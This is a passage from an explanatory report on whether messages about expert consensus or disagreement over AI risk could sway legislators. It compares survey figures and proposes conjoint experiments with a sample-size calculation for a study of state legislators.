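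An honest consensus message about AI would also be hard to write. Advocates of regulation could tell a legislator that 77% of the researchers in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Opponents could reply that 87% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Both claims would be accurate, and a person can consistently hold both views, but the two messages would probably push legislators in opposite directions. The 97% figure on climate measures agreement on the main factual question in that dispute, and neither survey figure does that for AI.

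Agreement on policy may be easier to communicate. A legislator could learn that the *AI 2027* co-authors and the two Princeton sceptics both support independent audits, even though they expect very different futures. A message about a few well-known opponents, rather than a percentage of experts, might work well because participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to be influenced most by people they trusted changing their minds. Nobody has yet tested whether such a message works.

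Researchers could measure the effect of expert disagreement with conjoint experiments, in which each participant judges several descriptions that differ in many features at once. This lets researchers estimate how much weight each feature carries. *What policymakers want* (2026) used such experiments in a November 2025 survey of 1,713 local policymakers across the United States, who had to recommend whether to expand a policy. A similar study on AI could vary how many experts think a danger is real, who they are, whether they support the bill, and what the bill would cost. It could then compare the influence of expert disagreement with that of cost, which the history of SB 1047 does not allow.

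The number of legislators limits what such a study could detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of size *d* in a simple comparison of two equal groups, using the usual 5% test for significance, each group needs about this many people:

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

If legislators responded like the public in the 27-country study, an experiment with 71 legislators in each group could detect the change in perceived agreement (*d* = 0.47). Detecting the change in their own beliefs (*d* = 0.10) would require about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in total, which is more than 40% of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States. Asking each legislator about several bills, as Zelizer did, would reduce the number needed.

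A small effect could still matter in a close vote, such as the House vote on the budget bill that contained the freeze on state AI laws, although few members would have based their vote on a whole budget on what experts thought about AI. The Senate's vote to remove the freeze was too lopsided for any effect measured in these experiments to have overturned it.
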